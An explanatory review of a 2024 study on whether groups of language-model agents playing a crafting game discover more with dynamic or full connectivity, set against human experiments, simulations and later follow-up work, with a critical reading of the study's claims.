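# Collective innovation in groups of language models: the 2024 study by Nisioti, Risi, Momennejad, Oudeyer and Moulin-Frier

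## Why the connections within a group might affect what it discovers

*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* is a study of language models that play a crafting game in groups and see one another's attempts. Eleni Nisioti, Sebastian Risi, Ida Momennejad, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Clément Moulin-Frier presented it at ALIFE, an artificial life conference in Copenhagen, in July 2024. They asked whether a group discovers more when all its members are in constant contact or when it is split into small subgroups that exchange visitors. Their main claim is that the split group discovers more.

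In collective innovation, members of a group discover new things by modifying and recombining what others have found. The wheelbarrow, for example, combines a lever and a wheel. Most technologies are beyond what any one person could invent, so researchers who study cultural change want to know what makes some groups better at inventing than others. Possible factors include the group's size and its connectivity, or who can see whose attempts and when.

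The players in the 2024 study, called agents, are copies of a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a fully connected group, every agent always sees all the others' attempts. A dynamic group starts as small subgroups, here three pairs, and its members sometimes visit another pair for a fixed time.

### The argument from premature convergence

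When every member of a group is connected to every other, a discovery reaches everyone at once. Everyone can then build on it, and the group keeps it even if its discoverer forgets it.

The argument against connecting everyone in a group is that players tend to copy whatever succeeds. Nisioti and colleagues illustrate this with wool, which a player in their game makes from scissors and sheep. Each comes at the end of a separate chain of combinations. If one member of a fully connected group of six takes the first step towards scissors, the other five see the new item, make it themselves and look for uses for it. Soon the whole group is working on scissors and nobody is getting nearer to sheep. If the same six players are instead split into three pairs that cannot see one another, one pair may work towards scissors and another towards sheep. When a member of the first pair later visits the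 second, they can combine the two pairs' discoveries to make wool.

This works only if agents copy readily, progress on one path draws effort away from the others, and the valuable discoveries need material from more than one path. Pairs must also not exchange visitors too early, because then they never diverge.

### A test with people

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested the argument on 144 students in Montpellier. The students played in groups of six, with twelve groups in each of two conditions. Each student had 72 trials to design a remedy against a virtual virus and earned money according to the total score. A remedy combined three ingredients from a starting set of six, which allowed 56 combinations.

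The scoring rule built two separate paths into the game. The six ingredients belonged to two hidden types, each with ingredients worth 6, 8 and 10 points, and a remedy scored

Score = (1 + 0.5α)(S₁ + S₂ + S₃) / β

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the values of the three ingredients, α is 0, 1 or 2 for one, two or three different ingredients, and β is 1 if they share a type and 2 if they do not. The best remedy within either type therefore scored 48, and the best one that mixed types scored only 28. Each 48-point remedy unlocked a new ingredient, A1 on one path and B1 on the other. A1 led on to A2 and A3 with rising scores, and the B path ran the same way. After that the rule changed: the fourth-level ingredient on either path required A3 and B3 together. A player well advanced on the A path who went back to explore the B path had to put up with lower scores for a while.

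In the fully connected condition, every student saw what the other five had tried after each trial and what each attempt had earned. In the partially connected condition, the six students formed three pairs, and for the first 36 trials each student saw only their partner's attempts. After that, one student at a time joined another pair for three trials, then returned to their original pair for three, until every student had made one visit.

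| Share of groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partially connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

A difference of seven groups to none, with twelve in each condition, is hard to attribute to chance. All seven groups that held both ingredients went on to combine them. The students' behaviour also fits the argument. In almost 70% of cases they adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, and the fully connected groups reached their best remedies after 35 trials on average, with half the game left.

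Before the visits began, the fully connected groups scored higher because six people were improving the same line of remedies. Isolation also didn't guarantee variety. In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path, so a visitor had nothing new to bring.

The experiment shows that people get trapped as the argument predicts when a problem has this structure. But Derex and Boyd chose that structure and made copying effortless. They point out that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory also lose skills, and they expect some intermediate level of contact to work best.

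### What the effect depends on

An earlier study had found the opposite. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem through different communication networks. Groups did better in networks that spread information quickly than in slow ones, even though the problem had features that researchers had expected to favour slow networks.

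Derex and Boyd replied that Mason and Watts had used a different kind of task. Mason and Watts's participants searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding position and could jump from any point to any other, so a group stuck on a middling peak could always reach a better one in a single move. In the remedy game, no single move reaches the fourth level, because the necessary ingredients do not exist until someone has completed both paths. This persuasively explains how both results can be true, and it limits the claim to problems in which discoveries build on one another. That limit may be too strict. In a data-science contest that Brackbill and Centola (2020) describe in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups with slower networks found better solutions in every trial.

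*Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) used a simulation to show that the best way to divide a population depends on the problem. In the simulation, 600 people developed inventions along a branching tree, and improving on an invention of complexity C required knowing at least C^r different items. When r is 1, the steps along a single branch are enough. When r is 1.3, a person with an invention of complexity 3 needs about four items, one more than a single branch supplies, and so has to learn something from another branch. The undivided population produced the most complex inventions when r was 1, but five subgroups did best when r was 1.3, and ten when r was 1.6. Sixty subgroups were too many, because each was so small that errors in learning wiped out complex inventions. Frequent movement between subgroups also removed the benefit of division, because everyone ended up knowing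 the same things.

How members learn from one another also matters. In the simulations Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) report in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, the rule by which individuals learned determined which kind of network did better. As the Max Planck Institute for Human Development explains in *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members adopt the most common solution, and networks that spread information more slowly do better when members copy whoever is doing best. A more recent model, *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), also allows people to work out solutions together. Slow networks do better when copying dominates, and highly connected ones do better when collaboration does. The argument from convergence therefore applies to groups whose members copy one another, especially those that copy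 their most successful members.

A third condition is how discoveries spread. Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated populations of 64, 144 and 324 agents that developed two lines of products and then had to combine them. When an agent that made a product passed the knowledge to all its contacts at once, fully connected populations took 65% longer to reach the combination than randomly wired ones with fewer links. The difference fell to 3% when agents passed knowledge to one contact at a time. Slow transmission, like missing links, gave both lines time to develop before one took over.

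That difference of 65% against 3% matters for the language-model study because its main group comparison shares each new item directly with all of an agent's neighbours. Cantor and colleagues also found that no network was best in every condition. A nested arrangement of groups within groups, which earlier work had identified as favourable, was the slowest in seven of eleven combinations of population size and number of links when agents broadcast their discoveries. Networks with strong internal divisions often reached the combination quickly under one-to-one transmission, but in large populations they were slow to spread it. Luck in the early steps mattered more than which partially connected network was used. The researchers concluded that full connection is a poor benchmark because it has far more links than any realistic network, and they recommended randomly wired networks for comparison.

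### From people to learning programs

Moulin-Frier came to the question through artificial agents. He joined Inria, the French computer science institute, as a permanent researcher in Bordeaux in October 2019, according to his CV (2020). He led ECOCURL, a project that helped to fund both the 2024 study and a 2022 forerunner. *Emergent communication through curiosity-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how ECOCURL's interest in cultural evolution led to a collaboration with Derex, and how language models later provided a new kind of agent for such experiments. Moulin-Frier shared the last-author position on the 2022 paper with Momennejad. Momennejad's review, *Collective minds* (2022), suggests that full connection may suit a group that needs to align its memories and beliefs, while Derex and Boyd's result favours partial connection for invention.

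*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of the 2024 study, introduced SAPIENS, a system of ten programs that learn by reinforcement, meaning they try actions and come to repeat those that earn rewards. Each program keeps a store of past experiences, which record situations, actions, outcomes and rewards, and trains a small neural network on samples from it. At the end of a round of play, a program may copy some of its experiences into its neighbours' stores. The neighbours then have more to learn from but can still act differently.

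The researchers compared four networks. One linked every program to every other, one formed a ring, and one was a "small world", in which most links are local and a few reach far across the group. The fourth changed over time, with programs grouped in pairs whose members occasionally visited another pair, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment. For comparison, the researchers ran ten programs that shared nothing, a single program, and two standard methods that pool the work of many programs in one learner. They ran each setup 20 times on each of three crafting tasks.

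The single-path task had only one line of inventions to follow. Success rates did not differ significantly between methods, and every group in the four networks found the best solution. The fully connected groups were on average the slowest of the four networks, though not by a statistically significant margin. Earlier work had suggested they would be the fastest on such a problem.

The merging-paths task worked like the remedy game. Two paths each ended in a modest reward, and to get the best result a player had to leave both and combine items from each. Dynamic groups succeeded in 65% of runs, small worlds in 30%, rings in 20%, and fully connected groups in none. The paper's appendix gives 75% for the dynamic groups, but they did better than the fully connected groups by either figure.

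Ten programs that shared nothing succeeded in 40% of runs, and their difference from the dynamic groups was not statistically significant. On this task, the evidence that constant sharing does harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that occasional sharing is better than none. The researchers had also tuned the length and frequency of visits on this same task, where short, frequent visits did badly because they mixed the group too soon. The evidence for visiting is stronger on the third task, in which only one of ten paths led to the best reward. The dynamic groups significantly outperformed every alternative on that task, including the programs that shared nothing.

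Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues could inspect the programs' memories, so they could look for the mechanism as well as the outcome. In the single-path task, programs in fully connected groups had the most varied individual experiences, but the group as a whole had the least varied store because its members had seen much the same things. Fully connected groups also had less variety among their members in the merging-paths task, where variety was needed. Derex and Boyd had to infer this loss of variety from what their students made.

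### What language models add

By 2024, studies had found an advantage for partially connected groups of people, simple simulated agents and reinforcement learners. But most of the simulated agents invented by random mutation and recombination, and the SAPIENS programs started with no knowledge of the items they combined. Those items were arbitrary symbols in small, hand-built recipe books.

Nisioti and colleagues changed this in three ways. First, their agents read the state of the game as text and reply in text. Second, the agents have prior knowledge, so a model may predict that fire and water make steam before trying the combination. Third, the agents play with the recipes of Little Alchemy 2, a commercial game with 720 items drawn from the real world, and their version sets no target and gives no reward for each discovery.

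Prior knowledge could change the effect of connectivity in either direction. An agent that already associates scissors and sheep with wool might pursue both paths unaided and gain little from a visitor. Six copies of the same model might also share biases and so choose the same path even in isolation, as the pairs did by chance in three of Derex and Boyd's groups. Which of these happens depends first on how well a single model explores the game alone.

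## The game, and how one language model plays it alone

A game of Little Alchemy 2 begins with four items: air, earth, fire and water. The player combines two items at a time and gets a new one if the game has a recipe for that pair. Items never run out, and some combine with themselves. In *WordCraft*, Jiang, Luketina and colleagues (2020) converted the game to text to test whether learning programs could use common sense. Many of the recipes they list are easy to guess, such as a farmer and a cow for milk, but others take more imagination, such as a unicorn and an ocean for a narwhal.

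Most pairs of items make nothing. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, count 3,452 working pairs among the 259,560 possible with all 720 items, or about one in 75. A player with n items can try n(n + 1)/2 pairs, counting each item with itself. The opening is easy because all ten pairs of the four starting items make something. After that, the share of working pairs falls as the player's inventory (the items available to combine) grows.

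### One turn of the text version

WordCraft replaced the original open game with short puzzles, each with a named target. Jiang and colleagues suggested the longer, open version as future work, and Nisioti and colleagues added it for the 2024 study. They define a task by its starting items I₀, a graph K of the valid combinations and their results, a target item g and a number of steps T. In a targeted task, the player has to make g. An open-ended task has no g, and the player has to discover as many items as it can.

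Each turn begins with a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt gives the rules and some example tasks with correct answers, then lists the current inventory, the target if there is one, the steps remaining, and the combinations already tried, with successes and failures listed separately. The model replies with two items and its reasons for choosing them. If K contains the pair, the new item is added to the inventory; otherwise, the pair is added to the list of failures.

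This summary keeps the prompt manageably short over hundreds of steps and spares the model from tracking its own attempts. If the model still repeats a combination, the program prompts it again, up to six times.

The model must name the two items before it gives its reasons. Nisioti and colleagues describe this as chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that improves a model's answers by having it reason in writing. But a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so reasons given after a choice cannot improve it, and the models in the study were in effect answering without reasoning first.

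### Making a named item

Nisioti and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turbo and Meta's open model Llama 2. Both are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

The difficulty of a targeted task depends on its number of distractors and its depth. Distractors are starting items that aren't used to make the target. Depth is the number of combinations needed to make the target. At depth 1 the player makes the target directly from two starting items, and at depth 2 it has to make an intermediate item first. The tasks had three or six distractors and a depth of 1 or 2, and players had six steps. The researchers ran ten trials of 50 tasks for each setting.

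The easiest tasks had two ingredients and three distractors, which make ten pairs of different items. If only one pair makes the target, a player who tries six different pairs at random will succeed 60% of the time, and one who makes six independent guesses, which may repeat, will succeed 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). The random player in the study succeeded about half the time, which fits a player that sometimes repeats a guess. GPT-3.5 turbo succeeded in 90% of these tasks and Llama 2 in 54%.

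Repetition explains much of Llama 2's low score. It repeated earlier combinations about four times per task, and often failed to find a new one even when the program asked again. If each repeat used up a step, Llama 2 had about two attempts left for new combinations, and two random guesses would succeed 20% of the time.

Nisioti and colleagues then ran two probes to find out what the models knew. In one, they replaced every item's name with a random string of five characters, so that the models could no longer use the names' meanings. In the other, they gave the models pairs of items that combine and asked what each pair would make. They scored the answers with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts.

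| Player | Success with real names | Success with random strings | Similarity of predicted and actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Random guesses | – | – | 0.51 |

Without meaningful names, GPT-3.5 turbo did about as well as the random player, so its advantage came from the names' meanings. Llama 2 fell to roughly the level of two random guesses. Nisioti and colleagues call the drop much steeper for GPT-3.5 turbo, but it lost 40 points while Llama 2 lost 31, which was a larger share of Llama 2's original score.

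On a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction score of 0.67 is a modest improvement over the 0.51 for random items from the game. Near misses also raise the score, but they are little help to a player planning two steps ahead, who needs to know exactly which item the first step will produce.

Both models did much worse at depth 2. Nisioti and colleagues conclude that searching over several steps is a qualitatively different problem from choosing a single combination, but some of the drop comes from the number of possibilities. With six distractors at depth 1, there are 28 pairs, and six different random guesses succeed 21% of the time. A depth-2 task with three ingredients and three distractors has 15 pairs at the start and 21 once the player has made the intermediate item. If no other pairs make anything, random guessing succeeds about 5% of the time. Still, extra distractors widened GPT-3.5 turbo's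 lead over the other players, while extra depth narrowed its lead over Llama 2, which suggests a particular weakness in planning.

Targeted tasks were also difficult for a later model. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on WordCraft targets, with one attempt at each. Their program had the model write a plan and its reasoning before acting. The model succeeded in 55% of tasks when given a few human-written examples, and in 64% when also given records of its own past successes. Keeping only the most useful records raised that to 72%.

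### Exploring without a target

For the open-ended task, Nisioti and colleagues gave each player the four original items and 200 steps, and averaged the results over ten trials. GPT-3.5 turbo did no better than random play. Llama 2 made six items on average, so it hardly got past the start of the game, where every pair of items combines.

GPT-3.5 turbo's result is the more surprising of the two. Even a player with no plan should do somewhat better by choosing pairs that sound likely to work, and the targeted tasks had shown that GPT-3.5 turbo could recognise such pairs when it was given a target. Without a target, it did not use that ability effectively.

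The best player used empowerment, a strategy of making the items that open up the most further combinations. Pan and colleagues give the example of "human", which leads to 83 new items in combination with others, while "alien" leads to only one. A player following this strategy would make the human first. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, set out the calculation for a pair of items e₁ and e₂:

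Empowerment(e₁, e₂) = P(success) × Σ P(r) × E(r)

Here P(success) is the estimated chance that the pair makes anything, and P(r) is the estimated chance that the result is item r. E(r) is the number of items that r can help to make, or zero if the player already has r. The sum runs over all possible results. Colas and colleagues chose this model for their simulated players because it best predicts the combinations that people try in Little Alchemy 2.

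The empowerment player in the 2024 study had a large advantage over the language models because it could read the graph of answers. It looked up what each available pair would make, counted the valid combinations that used each result, and favoured the pair whose result had the highest count. The language models had to guess all of this. The empowerment player's score is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a fair standard for them, and comparing them with random play is more informative.

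### What later models could do

Pan and colleagues gave five newer models the same four starting items and 500 trials each.

| Player | Average number of items discovered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The human average comes from 29,493 people who made about 4.7 million attempts, an average of 159 each. About 90% of them stopped before 500 attempts, so the models had far more attempts than a typical person. GPT-4o's score therefore looks weaker than the table suggests, and it is less certain how far o1 was ahead of a person who made as many attempts.

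DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Pan and colleagues estimated how strongly each player's choices depended on empowerment and on uncertainty, which is highest for items the player has seldom used. Empowerment had almost no influence on most of the models, but it influenced o1 more than it influenced people. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, led the ordinary models to try more new pairs, but most of those pairs failed and the influence of empowerment did not change.

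Pan and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, check its past attempts and look for combinations that would open up new possibilities, but this did not close the gap. Its average rose to 43 items, which was not a statistically significant improvement. This suggests that GPT-3.5 turbo might not have done much better in the 2024 study if it had given its reasons before its choice. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, wrote far more than GPT-4o before each move and repeatedly discussed earlier attempts and the likely results of new ones.

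The "too fast" in the paper's title refers to what happens inside Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text through many layers in sequence. Signals that tracked uncertainty and the model's eventual choice were strongest in the first two layers, and the signal for empowerment was strongest at layer 72. Pan and colleagues infer that the model settles on a choice before it takes empowerment into account. Switching off the empowerment signal reduced the model's use of that strategy, but strengthening the signal did not help the model discover more. The researchers made these measurements only in Llama models, so the results do not show that reasoning models do better because they avoid this problem.

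These results supersede the 2024 finding that language models explore no better than chance. They are no longer recent either, because Pan and colleagues used the December 2024 version of o1. By August 2026, Colas and colleagues were using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash as a player in their version of the game.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

Complete lists of the game's recipes are available online. Jiang and colleagues cite one on the gaming site IGN that they consulted in June 2020, before any of the models in these studies existed. So a model might make the right combination either because it has good general knowledge or because its training text included the recipe.

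Nisioti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for memorisation. Their experiments do not distinguish between common sense, an ability to explore and memory of the game's solution. Pan and colleagues do not report testing for it either.

The test with random strings cannot distinguish memorised recipes from ordinary knowledge, because the strings keep the model from using either. The same is true of Alchemy-Random, a crafting game that Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) use in *Connect the Dots* to train models to learn from experience. Its item names have no real-world meaning, so a model can neither recall the recipes nor work them out from the names. A better test for the 2024 study would keep familiar items but give them new recipes that still made sense.

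There is good evidence that the meaning of words helps even without memorised recipes. Jiang and colleagues trained programs on 80% of the recipes and tested them on the rest. Programs that represented items with word vectors did much better on the unfamiliar recipes than programs without them.

GPT-3.5 turbo's performance also makes it unlikely that it could recall the whole list, though it may have remembered some recipes. If it had known them all, it would have predicted the results of combinations almost perfectly and discovered far more items than a random player in 200 steps. Memory is harder to rule out for o1, whose 177 items could have come from reasoning, memory or both. Its apparent use of empowerment does not help to distinguish between them, because a model that had memorised the recipes would also know which items had the most uses.

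Nisioti and colleagues maintain that their conclusion about groups is valid even if the model has memorised recipes. The same model plays in both kinds of group, so both have access to any recipes it memorised. But memorised recipes, like any other prior knowledge, could still change the size of the difference between the two kinds of group.

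## How the models share attempts, and what connectivity changes

Nisioti and colleagues used only GPT-3.5 turbo for the group experiment because Llama 2 had played too badly alone. Each group had six copies of the model, with the same weights, instructions and four starting items. The copies differed only in their inventories and records of attempts, which diverged because the temperature was high enough for them to make different choices.

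Nisioti explains in the study's code repository, *CoLLM Collectives of Large Language Models*, that each of the six agents has its own copy of the game and that they play one after another. The agents do not share a stock of items, and they affect each other only through their prompts.

### What an agent sees of its neighbours

A single player's prompt lists the combinations that player has already tried. In a group, the program adds two more lists, one of combinations that worked for the agent's neighbours and one of combinations that failed for them. The agents do not choose what to share, and they cannot ask each other questions or agree to divide the work.

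An agent that sees how a neighbour made an item must still make it in its own game before using it. In the wool example, an agent with scissors might visit a pair that has made a sheep. The visitor can read the hosts' combinations, but it must repeat each step towards the sheep before it can try combining the sheep with its scissors. It should do this before the visit ends, because the lists cover only current neighbours. Its partner at home then has to repeat the same steps.

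In the fully connected group, the lists always cover the other five agents. In the dynamic group, they cover one partner, except during visits to another pair. Agents visit a randomly chosen pair with probability 0.2, and each visit lasts 50 of the game's 200 steps. Derex and Boyd's students were away for only three of their 72 trials.

The students also spent the first half of their game in isolated pairs. Nisioti and colleagues mention no such period for the models, and they do not specify how often the program decides whether a visit happens. The first visit comes at about the fifth step on average if the program decides once per step for the whole group, and sooner if it decides separately for each agent. Either way, the pairs would have little time to develop different inventories before they start to mix.

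### How well the agents copied

To find out whether the agents learned from their neighbours, Nisioti and colleagues counted the steps between an item's appearance in a neighbour's inventory and its appearance in the agent's own. The agents were slow to copy, and the number of items they could have made but had not grew as the game went on. The researchers call this imperfect copying. The delay was longer in fully connected groups.

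They suggest two reasons for the longer delay. One is that an agent with more neighbours has more to copy. An agent tries one combination per step, while five neighbours can make up to five new items between them, so it could fall behind even if it only copied, though it could keep up with one partner. The other is that its prompt is longer. By the end of the game, a fully connected agent's lists could contain about 1,000 combinations tried by others, compared with about 200 for an agent that had stayed with one partner. The experiment does not show which reason matters more.

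Some of the difference may also come from how the researchers measured copying, because an agent can make an item that a neighbour already has without copying it. Suppose that agents ignored each other, and that each made a certain item at some point in the game, with every moment equally likely. If an agent's only partner made the item first, the agent would make it a third of the game later, on average. If the agent had five neighbours and at least one made the item before it did, the average delay after the first neighbour would be 43% of the game, because the earliest of five discoveries tends to come sooner than a single partner's. Fully connected agents could therefore seem slower to copy even if no agent was copying.

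People copied much faster in Derex and Boyd's experiment, where students usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials. The students earned money for high scores and could click on a new ingredient in another player's record to see how to make it. GPT-3.5 turbo had no such incentive, and its lists did not show which of its neighbours' successes were most useful.

GPT-4o, a newer model, also kept little of what others passed to it, though in a very different task. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues placed people, copies of GPT-4o or a mixture of both on a five-by-five grid. Over 25 rounds, participants chose stories from neighbouring positions and rewrote them. The first story was about John, who thinks he has lost his key until he hears his cat playing with it. The words "John", "cat" and "keys" lasted until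 the end in the all-human network. In the all-AI network, they disappeared and words such as "celestial" and "dreams" became common.

The GPT-4o agents preserved little of the original stories, but the instructions asked for creative elaboration, so this does not show that the model was unable to copy. The stories in the all-AI network still became less varied over time. Shiiku and colleagues found that the model kept returning to certain themes, especially space. Instances of one model may therefore converge because they have the same tendencies, even if they do not copy each other.

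### When the dynamic groups did better

When GPT-3.5 agents had to do their own copying, Nisioti and colleagues found no difference between dynamic and fully connected groups. The dynamic groups did better only under imposed copying, which the researchers call a perfect copy mechanism. Under this rule, whenever an agent makes a new item, the program puts it straight into the inventories of all its neighbours.

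The researchers also tested groups of random players and groups of empowerment players. Dynamic groups did best with both.

| Players | How an agent gets to use a neighbour's item | Better group |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Can combine any item in a neighbour's inventory | Dynamic |
| Empowerment | Can combine any item in a neighbour's inventory | Dynamic |
| GPT-3.5 turbo with imposed copying | Receives the item automatically | Dynamic |
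| GPT-3.5 turbo without imposed copying | Has to make the item itself | No difference seen |

Dynamic connectivity therefore helped in all three comparisons where copying took no effort, but made no visible difference in the one where agents had to copy for themselves. The paper shows the group scores in a graph but doesn't state them in the text, and it reports no test of statistical significance.

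Nisioti and colleagues write in their abstract that "groups with dynamic connectivity out-compete fully-connected groups", but the experiment supports a narrower claim, that dynamic groups of GPT-3.5 agents discovered more when a program did the copying for them. They state this condition in the introduction and results but omit it from the abstract and discussion. When they write in the discussion that their conclusion "remains valid", they are addressing the concern that the model might have memorised the game's recipes, not the imposed copying.

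Imposed copying also changes what the experiment tests. In a fully connected group, all six agents have the same items at all times, so the group resembles one player with six attempts per step. The agents no longer need to notice a useful discovery and reproduce it, which is the part of social learning that GPT-3.5 turbo did badly. They only have to choose the next combination, and on its own the model had explored no better than a random player. It is therefore not very surprising that its groups responded to connectivity as the random groups did.

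The researchers attribute the lack of a difference without imposed copying to agents being less influenced by their connections when they copy imperfectly. Alternatively, slow copying might have kept the fully connected groups varied enough to avoid the usual disadvantage of full connection. According to He, Kuhlman and Deng's *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), Mason and Watts gave a similar explanation for the success of their well-connected human groups. In their account, people copied their neighbours only partly and with errors, which preserved enough variety for fast networks to do well. Cantor and colleagues' simulations also fit this explanation, since full connection did much less harm when discoveries spread slowly.

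Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, cite the 2024 study to support the view that partial copying preserves exploration. But the study shows only that GPT-3.5 agents copied late, not that their groups explored more widely as a result.

The 2024 study had no comparison group of six agents that could not see each other's attempts. If such a group had discovered as much as the two connected groups, it would probably have meant that the connected agents made little use of what they saw. In their 2026 follow-up, Colas and colleagues included simulated players that shared nothing, and these scored about as well as dynamic pairs.

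Nisioti and colleagues point out that dynamic groups are cheaper to run than fully connected ones, so they could be preferable even when they discover no more. Agents in dynamic groups receive shorter lists from their neighbours, and a model call usually costs more when the prompt is longer.

### Why a split group might discover more

Nisioti and colleagues say dynamic groups do better because the game branches, and agents that follow one another down one branch neglect the others.

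This explanation comes from experiments in which following a path had consequences that it does not have in Little Alchemy 2. Derex and Boyd's students stayed on one path because its improved remedies brought higher rewards than the first steps on the other. Visits even caused the problem in two of the partially connected groups. Their pairs had begun on different paths, but the less successful pairs saw a more rewarding one through these visits. Everyone then converged on it, and the groups failed to find both of the ingredients they needed.

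Little Alchemy 2 has no such trap, at least in the open-ended version. Items have no payoffs and never run out, so an agent that has made scissors can start working towards a sheep, losing only a few steps. Under imposed copying, all agents connected to the one that made the scissors receive them automatically, so they don't have to follow it. Agents may still concentrate on the newest items, but the game does not reward them for doing so.

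The random groups also pose a problem for the explanation. Random players do not follow successful neighbours or prefer one path to another, yet they too did better with dynamic connectivity, so something other than a tendency to follow success must have helped them.

Duplicated effort is another possible explanation, though the paper does not discuss it. At the start of the game there are ten possible pairs. If six agents each choose one independently and at random, they try 10 × (1 − 0.9⁶), or about 4.7, different pairs on average. Language models are likely to overlap more, because they choose some pairs more often than others. If each agent chose the same favourite half the time and otherwise picked at random from the other nine, the six would try only about 3.6 different pairs on average.

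This waste is the same in both kinds of group at the first step but differs later. With imposed copying, six fully connected agents have identical inventories and very similar prompts, so they may keep choosing the same combinations. Pairs with different inventories are less likely to do so. But separate pairs cannot see what other pairs have already tried, so they also waste effort on repeats that fully connected agents can avoid. For random players with a long list of options, this second kind of waste is probably greater, since six random choices from 100 options are nearly all different. Fewer identical choices within a step therefore explain the advantage more convincingly for language models and empowerment players than for random ones.

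The order of play could also matter, because a fully connected group can avoid much of the overlap within a step if each agent sees what the previous ones have just tried. The repository describes agents as playing in turn, but it is unclear from this description whether the program updates the prompts between one agent's turn and the next.

He and colleagues provide better evidence that identical agents can hinder each other. They had 16 copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b play Mason and Watts's map-search game for 15 rounds. Each agent saw the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours, and the researchers compared eight networks that differed in how many steps separated the agents. By default, the agents tended to start near the centre of the map, and the network had no significant effect on their total payoff. The researchers then added one sentence telling agents to choose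 their first position at random. With this instruction, networks with shorter paths did significantly better. The added sentence itself raised payoffs by more than three times the estimated difference between the networks.

The agents on the map mostly copied where their neighbours had searched, with little regard for how well those positions had scored. Shorter paths between agents helped on the map, while dynamic groups did better in the crafting game. The tasks differ, though, because agents on the map could reach any position in one move. Varied starting choices mattered more than the network, and this result is more relevant to the 2024 study. Nisioti and colleagues relied on random sampling to make their agents differ and did not test a stronger method, such as giving each agent a different first combination.

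For random players, the size of the inventory may matter more. An agent with 10 items can try 55 pairs of items, and one with 30 can try 465. Since the share of pairs that work generally falls as an inventory grows, a random player with a large inventory may waste more of its attempts. Imposed copying gives fully connected agents the largest inventories, while agents in separate pairs choose from fewer items. This could favour dynamic groups, unless their agents spend too much time rediscovering the same items.

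These explanations make different predictions. If following success is the problem, fully connected agents should concentrate on combinations that use their neighbours' latest discoveries. If repeated effort is the problem, they should often choose the same combination in the same step. If large inventories are the problem, attempts should fail more often even when the agents all try different combinations. The paper reports none of these measurements. It also doesn't report how much the pairs' inventories differed before a visit, although Nisioti and colleagues had measured such variety in their 2022 study of reinforcement learners.

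### What the researchers did not compare

Nisioti and colleagues also report that dynamic groups outperform a single model. This is a much easier test for the group, because in 200 steps six agents make 1,200 attempts and a single agent makes 200. A fairer comparison would give the single agent 1,200 steps, or count all the different items found by six agents playing separately. Without either comparison, it is unclear how much of the group's advantage comes from sharing rather than from the extra attempts.

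For open-ended tasks, the researchers measured performance by the size of an agent's inventory, but they do not explain how they combined the inventories of six agents. This matters because three pairs with different items from one another could score low on average inventory size but high on the number of different items across the group.

The study's results cannot separate the benefit of meeting new neighbours from the benefit of having fewer of them, because agents in the dynamic group both move around and have fewer neighbours at any one time. The study did not include permanent pairs that never exchange visitors, which would show whether the visits help, or a fixed network with few links, such as a ring, which would show whether movement is necessary.

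All the reported group results come from groups of six, and the open-ended experiments had only ten trials. Group size could change the result. In the 2022 study, larger groups of reinforcement learners did better when partially connected and worse when fully connected. Dynamic groups in that study did less well when learners shared very little, and fully connected groups did less well when learners shared large batches of experiences. Language models might respond differently, since each extra neighbour lengthens the prompt. Nisioti and colleagues call for larger experiments that vary how the models sample their answers, how the visits work and how complex the task is.

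## Network structure compared with the choice of what to share

In the 2024 study, an agent saw every attempt its neighbours made, useful or not, and nothing from anyone else. In August 2026, Colas and colleagues tested whether a group discovers more when a program chooses what to send to whom. Nisioti, Oudeyer and Moulin-Frier worked on both studies, and Derex joined them for the second.

Colas and colleagues call such a program a transmission protocol. At each step it reads every agent's inventory and memories (records of the combinations the agent has tried) and determines which memories go to which agents. A network is a limited kind of protocol whose links may change over time but do not depend on what the agents know. Protocols have no access to the game's recipes and cannot choose an agent's next combination.

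### One step of the game

Ten agents start with the usual four items and play for 150 steps. At each step, the agents each try one combination at the same time, and then the protocol sends out memories. An agent can receive at most 20 memories per step; if the protocol sends more, the game picks 20 at random. The agent can use the items in those memories only in its next combination.

Suppose one agent has made wool from scissors and a sheep, and the protocol sends this memory to an agent that has none of the three. The receiver can use each of them once. It might repeat the recipe to get its own wool, or combine the borrowed wool with something it already has. It keeps whatever it makes and loses the borrowed items. The receiver can also borrow the two items in a memory of a failed combination.

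The group's score is the number of different items its agents have made. Repeating the wool recipe therefore adds nothing to the score, although it may help the agent later. The 2024 study instead measured the size of an agent's inventory, so a copied item counted as much as a new one.

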